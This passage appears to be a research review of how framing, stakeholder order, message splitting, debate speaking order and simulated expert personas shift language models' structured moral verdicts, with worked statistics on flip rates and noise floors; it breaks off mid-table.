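# How framing, order and prompt wording change structured moral judgements by language models

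## Structured moral judgement and the meaning of sensitivity

A large language model is a computer program that continues a text by computing which words are likely to come next. People now ask these programs moral questions, from quarrels with a partner to matters of public policy. The simplest way is to describe the case and ask for a verdict. In structured moral judgement, the model instead reaches its verdict through set steps, such as listing the stakeholders (the people or groups the decision affects), stating their concerns, consulting simulated experts and combining the views.

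The steps in a structured moral judgement leave a record that a reader can check, and they make it harder to overlook somebody. They also create more points at which wording and order can affect the verdict. Someone has to describe the case, name the stakeholders and list them in some order, and a different description of the same facts may lead the model to a different verdict. In this report, "sensitivity" means that kind of change. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (Kilov, Guyot and colleagues, 2026) uses "moral sensitivity" in a positive sense, for the ability to pick out the morally relevant features of a situation and act on them. A model could have plenty of that ability and still change its verdict when the stakeholders are listed in a different order.

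### The steps, with a night shelter as the example

A town has to decide whether to close its night shelter. The decision affects the guests who sleep there, the staff who run it, the residents of the street and the shopkeepers nearby. A structured judgement of the case has six steps, and the way the case is presented can affect each of them.

| Step | In the shelter case | Where presentation can enter |
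|---|---|---|
| Case | Someone describes the shelter and the proposal to close it | Choice of words, choice of narrator |
| Stakeholders | Guests, staff, residents, shopkeepers | Which groups appear, under what names, in what order |
| Concerns | A bed in winter; jobs and safety; quiet at night; trade | Length and vividness of each entry |
| Expert views | The model plays a persona (an assigned role), such as a public-health doctor or a moral philosopher | Choice of persona, mention of rank or authority |
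| Aggregation | A rule turns the views into one verdict, for instance a vote | Which rule applies, and whether the prompt states it |
| Verdict | Close the shelter or keep it open | Direction of the question, answer format (yes or no, a rating, free text) |

Unlike the other steps, choosing an aggregation rule is itself a moral decision. A majority vote among the four groups can favour closing the shelter when a rule that protects the worst-off group would keep it open. If the prompt names no rule, the model still has to combine the views, and it may do so differently from one run to the next.

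### Two published designs

*Skin-in-the-Game* (Sel, Shanmugasundaram and colleagues, 2024) describes an early version of the procedure, now mainly of historical interest because the models behind it are long out of date. In its starting formula, the model should answer a question q by choosing the action a with the highest expected value of Agg(u₁, …, uₙ). Here u₁ to uₙ are the gains or losses of the n stakeholders in an imagined future, Agg is the aggregation rule, and the expectation is over the futures the model can imagine after a. Sel and colleagues mention two candidates for Agg: the welfare of the worst-off stakeholder, after the philosopher John Rawls, and the bargaining solution of the mathematician John Nash.

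This formula guided the writing of a series of questions, which the model answers one at a time. No software evaluates the formula itself. In the shelter case, the model would first list the stakeholders while imagining itself as the council, then examine the council's motives, then imagine the consequences of closure for each group. Next it would put itself in each group's place and state how severely the decision affects that group, work out the best and worst outcomes and their likelihood, and summarise. Finally, it would judge whether the action is right or wrong for the "collective good" of all stakeholders. Only that phrase represents Agg in the questions, and it doesn't specify whether to add up the gains and losses or to protect whoever stands to lose most.

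The procedure raised the accuracy of GPT-3.5 Turbo from 42% to 71% and that of GPT-4 from 78% to 86% on multiple-choice questions about short everyday stories. Sel and colleagues also reworded their prompts ten times, found an average accuracy of 70.5%, and concluded that the strategy matters more than the phrasing. That may be true of accuracy, but average accuracy doesn't measure how consistent the individual verdicts were. Two wordings can each score 70% and still disagree on up to 60% of the questions if their errors fall on different questions.

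A prompt in *Structured Moral Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) handles aggregation differently, by basing the verdict on a single group's view. The model lists the stakeholders, describes how each of them sees the matter, determines whose perspective is most justified, and ends with "support" or "oppose".

The more recent design comes from *Narration-of-Thought* (Cooper and Velásquez, 2026), which opens with an example similar to the shelter, a city that may close two blocks of a street to cars. The paper compares standard chain-of-thought, the plain instruction to think step by step, with a prompt that asks for a story in five parts: who is deciding, who has a stake and what it is, what each option leads to at least two steps ahead, what remains uncertain, and the decision. Cooper and Velásquez tested both prompts on 100 everyday dilemmas with gpt-5.4-nano, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1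 Fast Reasoning and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Under the plain instruction, 15–31% of the outputs named at most one party with a stake, and 50–72% expressed no uncertainty. The five-part prompt reduced those shares to about 1% or less and to 1–24%, respectively.

These figures measure what the reasoning mentions, not whether the verdicts became better or steadier. Cooper and Velásquez did not vary the order of the stakeholders or the wording of the cases, but they did remove the five instructions one by one on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Without the instruction to list stakeholders, the model named fewer of them, while the number of uncertainties it expressed hardly changed. So each part of the reasoning depends heavily on the sentence in the prompt that requests it.

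The same authors extended the prompt to a debate among three simulated stakeholders: the formal decider, the party whom the decision affects most, and a third party. In Round 0 each writes a five-part statement. They exchange rebuttals in Round 1 and restate their positions in Round 2. In Round 3 a moderator, also a language model, drafts a synthesis, which each agent accepts, accepts with modifications or rejects. In Round 4 the moderator works the requested modifications into a single proposal, and the agents vote to accept or reject it. The shelter case shows how much the choice of stakeholders matters, because with the council as decider and the guests as the most affected party, only one role remains for the staff, the residents and the shopkeepers. Neither this debate nor Skin-in-the-Game has a separate round of expert opinion; the nearest thing is an "External Advisor" role in one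 of Cooper and Velásquez's comparisons.

The rate of full agreement varied widely with how the procedure combined the agents' views. On five test scenarios, with gpt-5.4-nano and GPT-4o as the debaters, 6% of debates ended in full agreement when the agents had to choose from a fixed menu of actions, and 9% when they could propose their own. When the agents reviewed the moderator's synthesis in Round 3, none rejected it, but no debate reached full agreement because every agent wanted a different modification. In Round 4, 78 of 82 debates (95%) reached full agreement. Cooper and Velásquez attribute this to the integrated proposal, but Round 4 also removed the "accept with modifications" option, so their experiment can't separate the two causes.

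### How a shift passes from step to step

A model generates its output one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. The probability of each token depends on everything that precedes it:

P(x₁, …, x_T | prompt) = P(x₁ | prompt) × P(x₂ | prompt, x₁) × … × P(x_T | prompt, x₁, …, x_{T−1})

The model's earlier output therefore becomes input for later steps, just like the prompt. The list of stakeholders is part of the input for the concerns, the concerns are part of the input for the experts, and so on down to the verdict. If the description of the shelter opens with a shopkeeper's broken window, the shopkeepers may head the list and get the longest paragraph, which gives a simulated police officer more to comment on in their case than in the guests' case. This shift requires no new facts. A later step can also undo it. For example, a rule that gives every group one vote ignores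 the length of the paragraphs.

Two experiments show this dependence. When Sel and colleagues put all their questions into a single turn, instead of having the model answer them one by one before choosing, accuracy fell to 20%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) tested a simpler moral question, who is at fault in a personal conflict, without stakeholder steps. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5 72B were asked to give the verdict and then an explanation, or the reverse. On 100 unaltered stories per model, 22.8% of the verdicts differed between the two orders.

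Chance can also change a model's answer. A model picks each token at random, weighted by probability, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is (*The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs*, 2025). At temperature zero the model should always pick the most likely token, but in practice the results still vary. In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) attribute this to rounding. The processor adds numbers in an order that depends on what else it is computing, and the order changes how the results are rounded. In the four small open models they measured, the effect was considerable for tokens with a probability between 0.1 and 0.9 and much smaller near 0 or 1.

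*Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI That De-identification Systems and Their Gold Standards* (2026), a study of medical records, notes that changing a single early token alters the rest of a long output. Structured procedures are exposed to this because they produce so much text. Cooper and Velásquez's five-part answers were five to seven times as long as ordinary step-by-step ones. At temperature zero, *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) found different outputs from gpt-4o-mini about a quarter of the time. *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* (2026) holds that variation matters where it affects a property that the process depends on. By that standard, variation in a moral judgement matters when it changes the verdict, and different text can still lead to the same verdict.

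### Flips and noise

To measure sensitivity, researchers apply a perturbation, a deliberate change to the prompt, and see whether the verdict changes. The flip rate is the share of cases in which it does. An order effect is a change of verdict caused only by reordering the same material, such as moving the shopkeepers from last place to first. A framing effect is a change caused by describing the same facts or options differently. For example, "Should the town close the shelter?" and "Should the town keep the shelter open?" present the same choice. *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* (2026) points out that a model may keep its verdict when a question is paraphrased or reformatted, yet still answer differently depending on whether the question is worded positively or negatively.

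A flip rate means little without the noise floor, the share of cases in which the verdict changes when the identical prompt runs again. If a model answers "keep open" with probability p and "close" otherwise, two independent runs disagree with probability 2p(1−p), since each of the two possible orders of differing answers has probability p(1−p). At p = 0.9, this is 18%. A researcher who changes a comma, runs each version once and sees 18% of such verdicts flip therefore has no evidence that the comma had an effect.

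Over a set of cases, the noise floor is the average of 2p(1−p), and the close cases contribute most of it. If eighty cases have p = 0.99 and twenty have p = 0.6, about eleven of the hundred verdicts will change on a second run, and nearly ten of those will be among the twenty close cases.

A perturbation that changes the probability of a judgement from p to r produces a flip with probability p(1−r) + r(1−p). A change from 0.9 to 0.7 gives a flip rate of 34%, well above the 18% noise floor. A change from 0.9 to 1 gives only 10%, which is below the noise floor even though the perturbation made the judgement certain. Repeated runs of both versions avoid this problem because they allow a direct comparison of p and r.

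van Nuenen and Sachdeva report noise floors from 3.9% for GPT-4.1 to 13.4% for DeepSeek V3. They counted every case in which three runs failed to agree, which for a two-way verdict has probability 3p(1−p), so a two-run figure would be roughly a third lower. Either way, the 22.8% that came from swapping verdict and explanation stands well above it. Nor do flips occur only where the model was undecided to begin with: in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026), DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4.1 were decisive on the original scenarios and still reversed frequently when the scenarios gained emotional or consequentialist variations.

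Averaging results can hide order effects. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.2 and models from the Llama 4, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok families which of two moral violations was worse, then presented each pair in reverse. The question was simple and involved no stakeholder procedure. In 26 of 30 sets of comparisons, reversing the order changed the ranking of moral principles implied by the answers, or the way in which the answers failed to form a ranking. Random sampling did not cause these changes, because the team read the first-token probabilities directly. When they averaged over both orders and all levels of severity, four of the five models appeared to hold a coherent ranking. The paper notes that people also show order and framing effects in moral choices.

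The same prompt can also give different results on different days. A day after their main experiment, Cooper and Velásquez reran the plain step-by-step prompt on gpt-5.4-nano with 30 of the dilemmas. Outputs with at most one stakeholder, or with no uncertainty, had been common the day before, but the rerun produced none. They suspect that the provider had updated the model, though chance in a small sample is another possibility. Anyone who had tested the original prompt on the first day and an altered prompt on the second would have attributed the whole difference to the alteration.

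### New facts and new presentation

Some changes to a prompt should change the verdict. If the description of the shelter gains the sentence "The next shelter is forty kilometres away", the guests stand to lose more, and the model's judgement should reflect that. Moving the shopkeepers to the top of the list changes only the order, so it should not affect the judgement. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva draw this distinction between "dilemma-preserving" changes, such as a different narrator, and "dilemma-augmenting" ones, such as a narrator's admission of having behaved this way before.

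Kilov and colleagues set two conditions for a test with irrelevant material. The added material must leave the morally relevant structure of the case intact, and it must be capable of disturbing a model, since steadiness under a trivial change proves little. In their experiment, eight models listed the morally relevant features of 1,000 short cases, with and without distracting text. The distractions often changed how many features a model listed, but the content of the lists stayed much the same. Similar content does not guarantee a stable structured judgement. If the next step counts entries, a list with one entry for residents and a list with separate entries for parents, pensioners and tenants can produce different verdicts from the same content.

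The line between fact and presentation is not sharp, and *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) acknowledges that moral irrelevance is subjective and depends on context. "Rough sleepers" and "guests" refer to the same people but suggest different things about how they live and what the town owes them. "Most residents want it closed" is even harder to classify, because it reports wishes that a council may properly weigh and also puts pressure on whoever has to decide. Whether a flip after that sentence is an error depends on how much weight the majority's wishes deserve, which is itself part of the moral question.

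## The order in which stakeholders and reasons appear

The most thorough test of whether order affects models' moral judgements used reasons rather than stakeholders. It presented one reason for an action and one against it, in both orders.

### Two reasons in two orders

*Normative Robustness as a Frontier for Non-Verifiable Reasoning in LLMs* (Tennant, Henke and colleagues, 2026) uses 200 short dilemmas, half of them everyday human problems and half riskier decisions that an AI agent might face. In one everyday dilemma, the organiser of a charity event has little money and must decide whether to buy supplies from a dollar store. The cheap goods would let the event go ahead, but sweatshops made them.

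A user with a fixed script presented each dilemma in one of two ways, and the model could reply freely. In the one-message version, the user described the situation and gave both reasons, the model replied, and the user asked, "So what do I do?" In the two-message version, the user described the situation with only one of the reasons, then added the other after the model replied. The model replied again before the user asked the same question.

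Two orders and two lengths give four versions of each dilemma. The team also varied whether the user stated an opinion and whether the user raised a further point before the final question, which brought the total to sixty versions. With 200 dilemmas and four models, that made 48,000 conversations. The models were Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro (preview), Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 Pro, all with their reasoning modes on. Newer models have since succeeded all four. The team asked them a simple moral question, without instructing them to list stakeholders, consult experts or apply an aggregation rule.

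Gemini 3.1 Pro also acted as the judge, rating each reply on a nine-step scale from −1 (definitely don't do it) to 1 (definitely do it). On a sample of 50 items per model, its ratings exactly matched human ratings in 86% of cases, while two human raters matched each other in 94%.

Reversing the order of the two reasons changed the direction of the final advice in 13–22% of cases, depending on the model, with the highest rate for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Splitting the reasons across two messages instead of one changed it in 10–24%. These figures pool all versions, including those in which the user gave an opinion or brought up something new.

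Tennant and colleagues also tested whether the changes had a consistent direction, using a statistical model of the odds that a final rating falls above any given point on the scale. The table converts their estimates into odds ratios. A ratio of 1 means no effect, and "n.s." means not statistically significant.

| Model | Reason for comes last, compared with reason against last: one message | The same comparison: two messages | Two messages compared with one, reason against last | Two messages compared with one, reason for last |
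|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.02 (n.s.) | 1.66 | 0.82 | 1.33 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.10 (n.s.) | 1.55 | 0.78 | 1.10 (n.s.) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.04 (n.s.) | 1.48 | 0.72 | 1.02 (n.s.) |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 1.04 (n.s.) | 1.64 | 0.78 | 1.23 |

The order of the two reasons made no reliable difference on average when both came in one message. When they came in separate messages, all four models leaned towards whichever reason came last, a recency effect. An odds ratio of 1.66 would raise an even chance of recommending the action to 62%, but a 90% chance only to 94%, so the effect matters mostly in close cases.

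In two of the models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the recency effect was stronger for objections than for supporting reasons (last two columns). Mentioning the sweatshops in a separate, later message clearly lowered the rating, while mentioning the charity's needs in the same position hardly raised it.

The team tested directly whether the effect of order depends on the number of messages. This test was needed because a significant result in one condition and a non-significant one in another don't by themselves show that the conditions differ. A statistical model that included this dependence fitted the pooled data much better (χ² = 118.85 with one degree of freedom). The precision of the estimates is harder to trust, because the 12,000 conversations per model all come from the same 200 dilemmas and the analysis doesn't allow order to matter more in some dilemmas than in others. This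 probably makes the p-values too small. The direction of the effect is more reassuring, since it is the same in all four models and in both sets of dilemmas.

A separate analysis covered the reply immediately after the reasons, before the user made any further point. In the two-message version, putting the supporting reason last roughly doubled the odds of a higher rating in the everyday dilemmas for the two Gemini models and GPT-5.4 Pro. In the AI-agent dilemmas, it about tripled the odds for GPT-5.4 Pro and nearly quadrupled them for the Gemini models. For Claude Opus 4.6, the odds ratio was about 1.5 in both sets and not significant. The recency effect may therefore be strongest immediately after the second reason and weaken as the conversation continues, although the two analyses differ too much for an exact comparison.

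### How much of the flip rate could be noise

Tennant and colleagues ran each version once, at temperature zero and with one random seed (the number that initialises a random number generator), citing cost as the reason for not using more seeds. They therefore did not measure how often verdicts change between identical runs, which would help show how much of the 13–22% is due to chance. Small random differences can also grow over a conversation with two or three long replies. If chance changed as many verdicts here as van Nuenen and Sachdeva found with older models and a different kind of moral question, it could account for much of the 13% but not all of the 22%.

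The judge's errors also add noise. If it misclassifies the direction of the advice in a share e of replies, two replies that give the same advice will look like a flip with probability 2e(1−e), which is about 4% if e is 2% and 9.5% if e is 5%. The judge's 14% mismatch rate with human raters is only an upper limit on e, because many of the mismatches may be between neighbouring steps, such as 0.5 and 0.75, which leave the direction unchanged.

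A fair test of order effects needs two controls: a rerun of the identical prompt and a harmless edit to it, such as a paraphrase. At temperature zero, a model that gives two verdicts nearly equal probability may return the same one ten times in a row and still change it after any edit, even a new comma. Reruns alone would then show almost no noise, and the researcher would attribute a change in verdict to the order of the reasons when a trivial paraphrase could have caused it just as well.

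The direction of the flips is better evidence, because chance has no preference for the later reason. Let p be the probability that the model recommends the action when the reason for it comes last, and r the probability when the reason against it comes last. With independent runs:

flips towards the later reason = p(1 − r)

flips towards the earlier reason = r(1 − p)

The flip rate is the sum of these two probabilities. Their difference is p(1 − r) − r(1 − p) = p − r, which is the average effect of order. If p and r are both 0.6, each direction accounts for 24% of cases, so the flip rate is 48% even though order has no effect. If p is 0.65 and r is 0.55, the flip rate is almost the same, at 48.5%, but the difference rises from zero to ten percentage points because more of the flips are towards the later reason.

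For this reason, the recency effect across messages is the study's best-supported result, even though the 13–22% figure seems more striking. The average effect for single messages is near zero. Order may not matter there, or it may favour the earlier reason in some dilemmas and the later one in others, so that the effects cancel. Distinguishing between these explanations would require repeated runs of both orders on the same dilemma.

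Language models often change their decision in a legal case when the parties are reordered, even if they show no clear overall preference for the party named first or second. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) had models decide disputes, then reversed the order of the parties together with their arguments. The winner changed in 11–58% of trials, depending on the model. Claude Sonnet 4.5, with extended reasoning, switched in 18%, although it chose the first-named party in 43.5% of trials, which is not clearly different from half (p = 0.057). Two parties with a set of arguments each are fairly similar to a list of two stakeholders, although a lawsuit is not a moral dilemma.

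### Why a later reason might count for more

Models may use some parts of their input more than others. *Hearing the Order* (2025), a paper on audio models, cites earlier findings that moving a passage within a long text can substantially change a language model's output. Order had no average effect in the one-message dilemmas, where the two reasons were next to each other. In the two-message version, a reply of up to several hundred words separated them. If this distance explains the recency effect, the effect should be larger after long replies than after short ones.

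The content of that reply may matter more than its length. On average, the conversations tilted away from the first reason, even though the model had already taken a position in answering it. This may be because the reply partly dismisses the first reason before the second arrives. In one of the published conversations, a hotel guest wondered whether to expose the management's unethical practices and first mentioned the option of just enjoying the holiday. Claude Opus 4.6 called this argument weak. The guest then revealed that the management was exploiting local people and destroying the environment. By the final question, the conversation contained a rebuttal of the first reason but not of the second.

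Tennant and colleagues suggest another cause in a footnote but do not test it. They say transformers, the type of network behind these models, may be bad at state tracking, which means keeping an up-to-date record of the situation as new information comes in. Good state tracking would keep both reasons at their proper weight whatever their order, but without it the latest message would dominate the answer.

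The timing of a reason can also be a clue to what the user wants. A user who adds a consideration after hearing the advice may be disagreeing with it, and the team notes that users might raise points late to win the model over. In that case the model would be responding to an implied wish, much as three of the four models responded to views that the user stated outright. This would be a different fault from losing track of the first reason and would need a different remedy.

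A small change to the design could help to separate these explanations. Researchers could replace the model's intermediate reply with a fixed "Noted". If the recency effect disappeared, the reply's length or content must have caused it. If the effect remained, the more likely cause would be the break between messages, together with whatever the model infers from it. Researchers could test distance alone by putting several hundred words of neutral text between two reasons in a single message.

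The order of information in a prompt can also determine the order in which a model works through it. *Parameterized Argumentation-based Reasoning Tasks for Benchmarking Generative Language Models* (2025) used puzzles made of linked statements by several people. Shuffling the statements raised GPT-4o's score by about 8 points and lowered Claude 3.5 Sonnet's by about 16. In a worked example, GPT-4o went through the statements from top to bottom both times and reached the right answer only when the shuffle had put them in a more convenient order. Both models are old, and the puzzles have correct answers, unlike moral dilemmas. But a model that worked down a list of stakeholders in the same way would have already written about the shopkeepers' concerns when it reached the guests, or the reverse.

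### Speaking order when models debate

Some structured judgements gather several opinions before the verdict. In *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025) studied debates in which those opinions came from different models. They asked GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash who was to blame in 1,000 personal conflicts from a Reddit forum, choosing the conflicts on which commenters disagreed most. The models could give one of five answers, including a request for more information, and debated until they agreed, for at most four rounds. In the parallel format, all of them answered at once and then read each other's answers. In the sequential format, each model saw what the previous speakers had said in the same round.

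Speaking order had a very large effect. When GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered in parallel, they gave the same verdict in the first round on 66% of the stories. Nearly 90% of debates ended in first-round agreement when Claude spoke first, but only about 40% did when GPT-4.1 spoke first. Claude therefore agreed with GPT-4.1 less often after reading its verdict than when it answered independently. Gemini 2.0 Flash behaved like GPT-4.1. When it spoke second, about 90% of debates ended in the first round, compared with 53–54% in parallel.

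Sachdeva and van Nuenen estimated how much an earlier verdict in the same round changes the odds that the next speaker repeats it. Each earlier speaker that had given a verdict multiplied GPT-4.1's odds of giving the same one by 9.2. The factor was 5.2 for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 1.03, practically no effect, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In additional debates with DeepSeek-V3.2 it was about 0.5, so that model tended to give a different verdict from the ones it had just read.

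In the parallel format, GPT-4.1 revised its first verdict in at most 3.1% of debates, whereas the other two models did so in 28–41%. But it readily adopted others' verdicts when it had not yet given its own, so testing only the parallel format would have made it look the most resistant to influence of the three. A model's resistance in one format is therefore a poor guide to its resistance in the other.

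With three speakers, their order also mattered. When GPT-4.1 spoke first and Claude 3.7 Sonnet spoke last, the models ended up clearing the narrator of blame in over 70% of the stories. This effect disappeared when Claude spoke second.

The researchers ran each debate once, at temperature 1. As a rough check on consistency, they also had each model judge every story alone three times. GPT-4.1's solo verdicts matched its first-round verdicts from the parallel debates in 85–87% of cases, Claude's in 71–78% and Gemini's in 53–54%. The mismatches reflect both chance and the different prompt, so they don't measure chance variation alone, but they do mean that the outcome of a single debate is weak evidence. Chance can't plausibly explain a gap of fifty percentage points over 1,000 stories.

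Although the opening speaker often had the most influence in these results, this and the recency effect could both come from a model's tendency to agree with what it has just read. When one model reads two reasons in turn, that tendency favours the last reason. When several models respond in turn, each follows the one before, so the first verdict influences the rest. This would apply to a council of simulated experts if each expert reads the previous opinions before giving its own. However, the test used different models without assigned roles rather than such a council, and newer models have since succeeded all of them.

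### A thousand comments

Not every test finds an order effect. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) examined summaries of public opinion, a task close to combining stakeholders' views. The researchers collected 1,000 written comments on each of two topics, US tariff policy and the effect of AI on people's lives. GPT-5 mini and Qwen3-30B summarised the first 500 comments on each topic and then all 1,000. A smaller model, trained on human ratings, scored how well each summary represented each comment. The scores rose and fell along the list of comments, with no consistent trend.

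This is good evidence against a strong, general preference for the start or end of a long list, but weaker evidence about a list of four stakeholders. Among 1,000 comments on tariffs, many make the same point, so a summary can cover a comment from the middle of the list by drawing on a similar one near the top. In the shelter case, the guests may appear only once, so if the model neglects that entry, no other entry makes up for it. Comments without near-duplicates would be a better comparison. The study found that summaries represented minority opinions less well, by up to 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1, but its analysis of position averaged over all comments.

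The study also tested only for a steady rise or fall, so it could miss a model that favours both ends over the middle. The scoring model agreed only moderately with human raters (a correlation of about 0.48), which makes small effects hard to detect. The most important limitation is that the study measured whether a summary covers a comment. A model can mention every group and still give a verdict that depends on which group appeared last.

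### Lists of named stakeholders

No published study appears to have tested the effect of order directly by shuffling a list of named stakeholders in a structured prompt and counting how often the model's verdict changes, though a few come close.

Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, asked Llama 3.1 8B to rank five stakeholders (shareholders, employees, customers, communities and sustainability) in eight business decisions. Each stakeholder came with a one-line request, such as "Avoid layoffs and protect benefits." Park randomised the order of the list for each sample to keep a fixed order from biasing the results. Because the results average over these orders, they don't show how much a stakeholder gains from being listed first. Someone could measure this by sorting the 400 rankings from each of the model's two versions by list position.

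*Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models* (2025) comes closer to showing an order effect, although its models divided goods rather than judging an action. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and other models allocated goods among several people who valued them differently, and the paper reports that their answers were sensitive to the order in which the prompt presented the people or the goods. The models explained that they handed out the goods one at a time, each to somebody who valued it highly. This procedure could produce order effects, because an early allocation limits what is left for everyone else.

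In *LLM Voting* (2024), models voted on a list of 24 projects. Reversing the list changed LLaMA-2's votes so much that the rank correlation between the two sets was −0.2 (1 means an identical ranking and −1 a complete reversal). GPT-4's votes were steadier when only the order changed, but reversing the projects' identification numbers changed them noticeably. Neither model simply favoured the projects at the top of the list.

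The tests with pairs of reasons support only a limited inference about stakeholder lists. If the whole list arrives in one message, the nearest comparison is the one-message version of the dilemmas, which gives no reason to expect a general advantage for the last group, though individual verdicts might still flip. If the groups or their representatives appear one after another, with a reply from the model after each, a recency effect becomes more likely. The direction of any order effect is still uncertain, because order effects don't always transfer between tasks. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) found that the same model can lean towards the first or the last answer option depending on the labels.

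Two reasons can appear in only two orders, while four stakeholder groups can appear in 24, and a group can end up in the middle of the list. A group may also be split between the two sides, since some residents may want the shelter to stay. Four well-chosen orders put each group in each position once, and repeated runs of each order would show whether the judgements favour the guests more when they are listed first than when they are listed last.

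In many structured procedures the model writes the list itself, so researchers can't test the effect of order by shuffling the user's prompt. They would have to rearrange the model's list and let it continue from there. Otherwise, finding that the model usually favours the group at the top would not show that position helped, because the model may have put that group first for the same reason that it later decided in its favour.

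## Which experts are consulted and whose authority is mentioned

In many structured moral judgements, one model supplies all the expert opinions by playing one persona after another. The choice of personas and their descriptions can both affect the verdict, as can a person's title in the case, such as "professor" or "surgeon".

### Building a simulated expert

The shortest way to create an expert is an instruction such as "adopt a deontological perspective" (deontology is the family of moral theories based on duties). In pilot sessions for *Ethics Training Agents* (2026), a discussion system for teaching ethics, such instructions often produced vague answers, so the developers replaced them with characters. The deontologist became a philosophy student with a background in political science who emphasises duties and often stresses worst-case scenarios. To check the characters, the team agreed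 on three general ideas that each one should contribute at every stage of a discussion.

*Simulating Ethics* (Zohny, 2025) uses a more detailed template in a system called ADEPT (AI Deliberative Ethics Protocol Toolkit). Each persona has a file that sets out its guiding principle, theoretical approach, typical questions, decision criteria, style of argument and "forbidden moves". The deontologist, for example, is told to put strict duties above consequences and never to trade one person's rights for another's gain.

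Such a file can largely determine the vote. The Catholic bioethicist has to reject any action directly intended to cause an innocent person's death, which makes it hard to support taking a ventilator from one patient to give it to another. The label alone has much less influence. The deontologist in *Ethics Training Agents* focuses on worst-case scenarios, which are consequences, while ADEPT's deontologist may not treat consequences as decisive. Two panels that both include "a deontologist" could therefore disagree because different people wrote the descriptions.

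An ADEPT debate has three phases: opening statements, rebuttals and a secret ballot. In each phase the model receives the persona's file, the case, the options and what the personas have said so far. Each persona votes for one of four fixed options and gives its reasons, and a simple count of the votes gives the result.

### Two panels on ventilators

Zohny tested ADEPT on a case in which an English hospital group has 32 ventilators and expects 58 patients who need one within 72 hours. The panel had to recommend one of four rules:

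- **Reassess and withdraw:** give ventilators to the patients most likely to survive, check again every 48 hours, and move a ventilator to someone else if its user's outlook worsens too far.
- **Tie-break lottery:** rank patients by prognosis and settle ties for the last ventilator by a lottery that favours people from deprived areas and front-line health staff.
- **No withdrawal:** allocate once by prognosis and continue treatment unless it becomes futile.
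- **Essential workers first:** as in the first rule, but with extra points for essential workers.

OpenAI's o3 model (May 2025, since succeeded) played every member of the two six-member panels that debated the case. For the second debate, Zohny kept four members and replaced the Catholic bioethicist and the care ethicist with a deontologist and a legal arbiter.

| Persona | Vote in Debate 1 | Vote in Debate 2 |
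|---|---|---|
| Disability-rights advocate | Tie-break lottery | Tie-break lottery |
| Intensive-care nurse | Reassess and withdraw | Tie-break lottery |
| Consequentialist | Reassess and withdraw | Tie-break lottery |
| Virtue ethicist | Tie-break lottery | No withdrawal |
| Catholic bioethicist | Tie-break lottery | (absent) |
| Care ethicist | Tie-break lottery | (absent) |
| Deontologist | (absent) | No withdrawal |
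| Legal arbiter | (absent) | Tie-break lottery |
| **Result** | Lottery 4, reassess and withdraw 2 | Lottery 4, no withdrawal 2 |

The tie-break lottery won 4–2 in both debates, but with different supporters. According to Zohny's abstract, four continuing members changed their final positions. The published ballots show only three changed votes, because the disability-rights advocate chose the lottery both times.

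A new member can affect the result by voting or by changing how the others vote. If the four continuing members had voted as before, the second panel would have split 3–2–1, with the lottery ahead but short of a majority. Their changed votes produced the majority and removed all support for withdrawing ventilators.

The consequentialist's change is the most puzzling. In Debate 1 it estimated that reassessment would save six to nine more people than fixed allocation. In Debate 2 it also counted the harm from lawsuits, lost public trust and staff trauma, and concluded that this outweighed the benefit of the extra survivors. Zohny points out that the persona never explained how it had assessed this harm or why it had become important, and calls the reasoning "adaptively convenient".

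Part of the disagreement may arise because the tie-break lottery option doesn't mention withdrawal. In Debate 2, the nurse supported the lottery on the grounds that it guaranteed staff would not have to take a ventilator from a patient who was benefiting. The virtue ethicist rejected it on the grounds that only the no-withdrawal rule guaranteed this. Their votes may differ more because they read the lottery rule differently than because they hold different moral outlooks.

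The larger problem is that Zohny ran each panel only once, at a temperature of 0.7, so the effect of the new members can't be separated from chance. Suppose that, with the panel unchanged, each continuing member would choose its usual option 80% of the time and one particular alternative the other 20%. Each member's vote would then differ between two runs 32% of the time (2 × 0.8 × 0.2). If the votes were independent, at least three of the four would differ about 10% of the time. But the members read the same transcript, so one unusual argument could sway several of them together, making a large shift even more likely. Zohny acknowledges that two debates are too few to show how consistent the outcomes are.

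Replacing two members at once also makes it hard to tell which change mattered. Zohny writes in *Press Replay on Ethics*, his general-audience summary for the Uehiro Oxford Institute, that the nurse switched once the legal adviser explained the risks of withdrawal. But the reasons quoted from the nurse's ballot concern the bond between staff and patient and don't mention the law. Repeated debates with only one member replaced at a time would test his explanation.

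### Personas in larger experiments

Larger studies can separate the effect of a persona from chance, though their questions are simpler and they involve no expert panel. Costa, Alves and Vicente (2025), in *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models*, gave 15 models a standard psychological questionnaire with 30 items. For each item, the model rated from 0 to 5 either how relevant a consideration is to right and wrong or how much it agreed with a moral statement. Each model answered every item ten times in each of 100 roles, at a temperature of 0.1.

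For each item, the team averaged the ratings under each persona and then took the standard deviation of these averages across personas. The persona effect, S, is the mean of these standard deviations over all items. The noise is the standard deviation across identical runs, averaged over personas and items. The table shows five of the models, with the ratio of the two quantities in the last column.

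| Model | Persona effect (S) | Noise between identical runs | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.75 | 0.009 | 81 |
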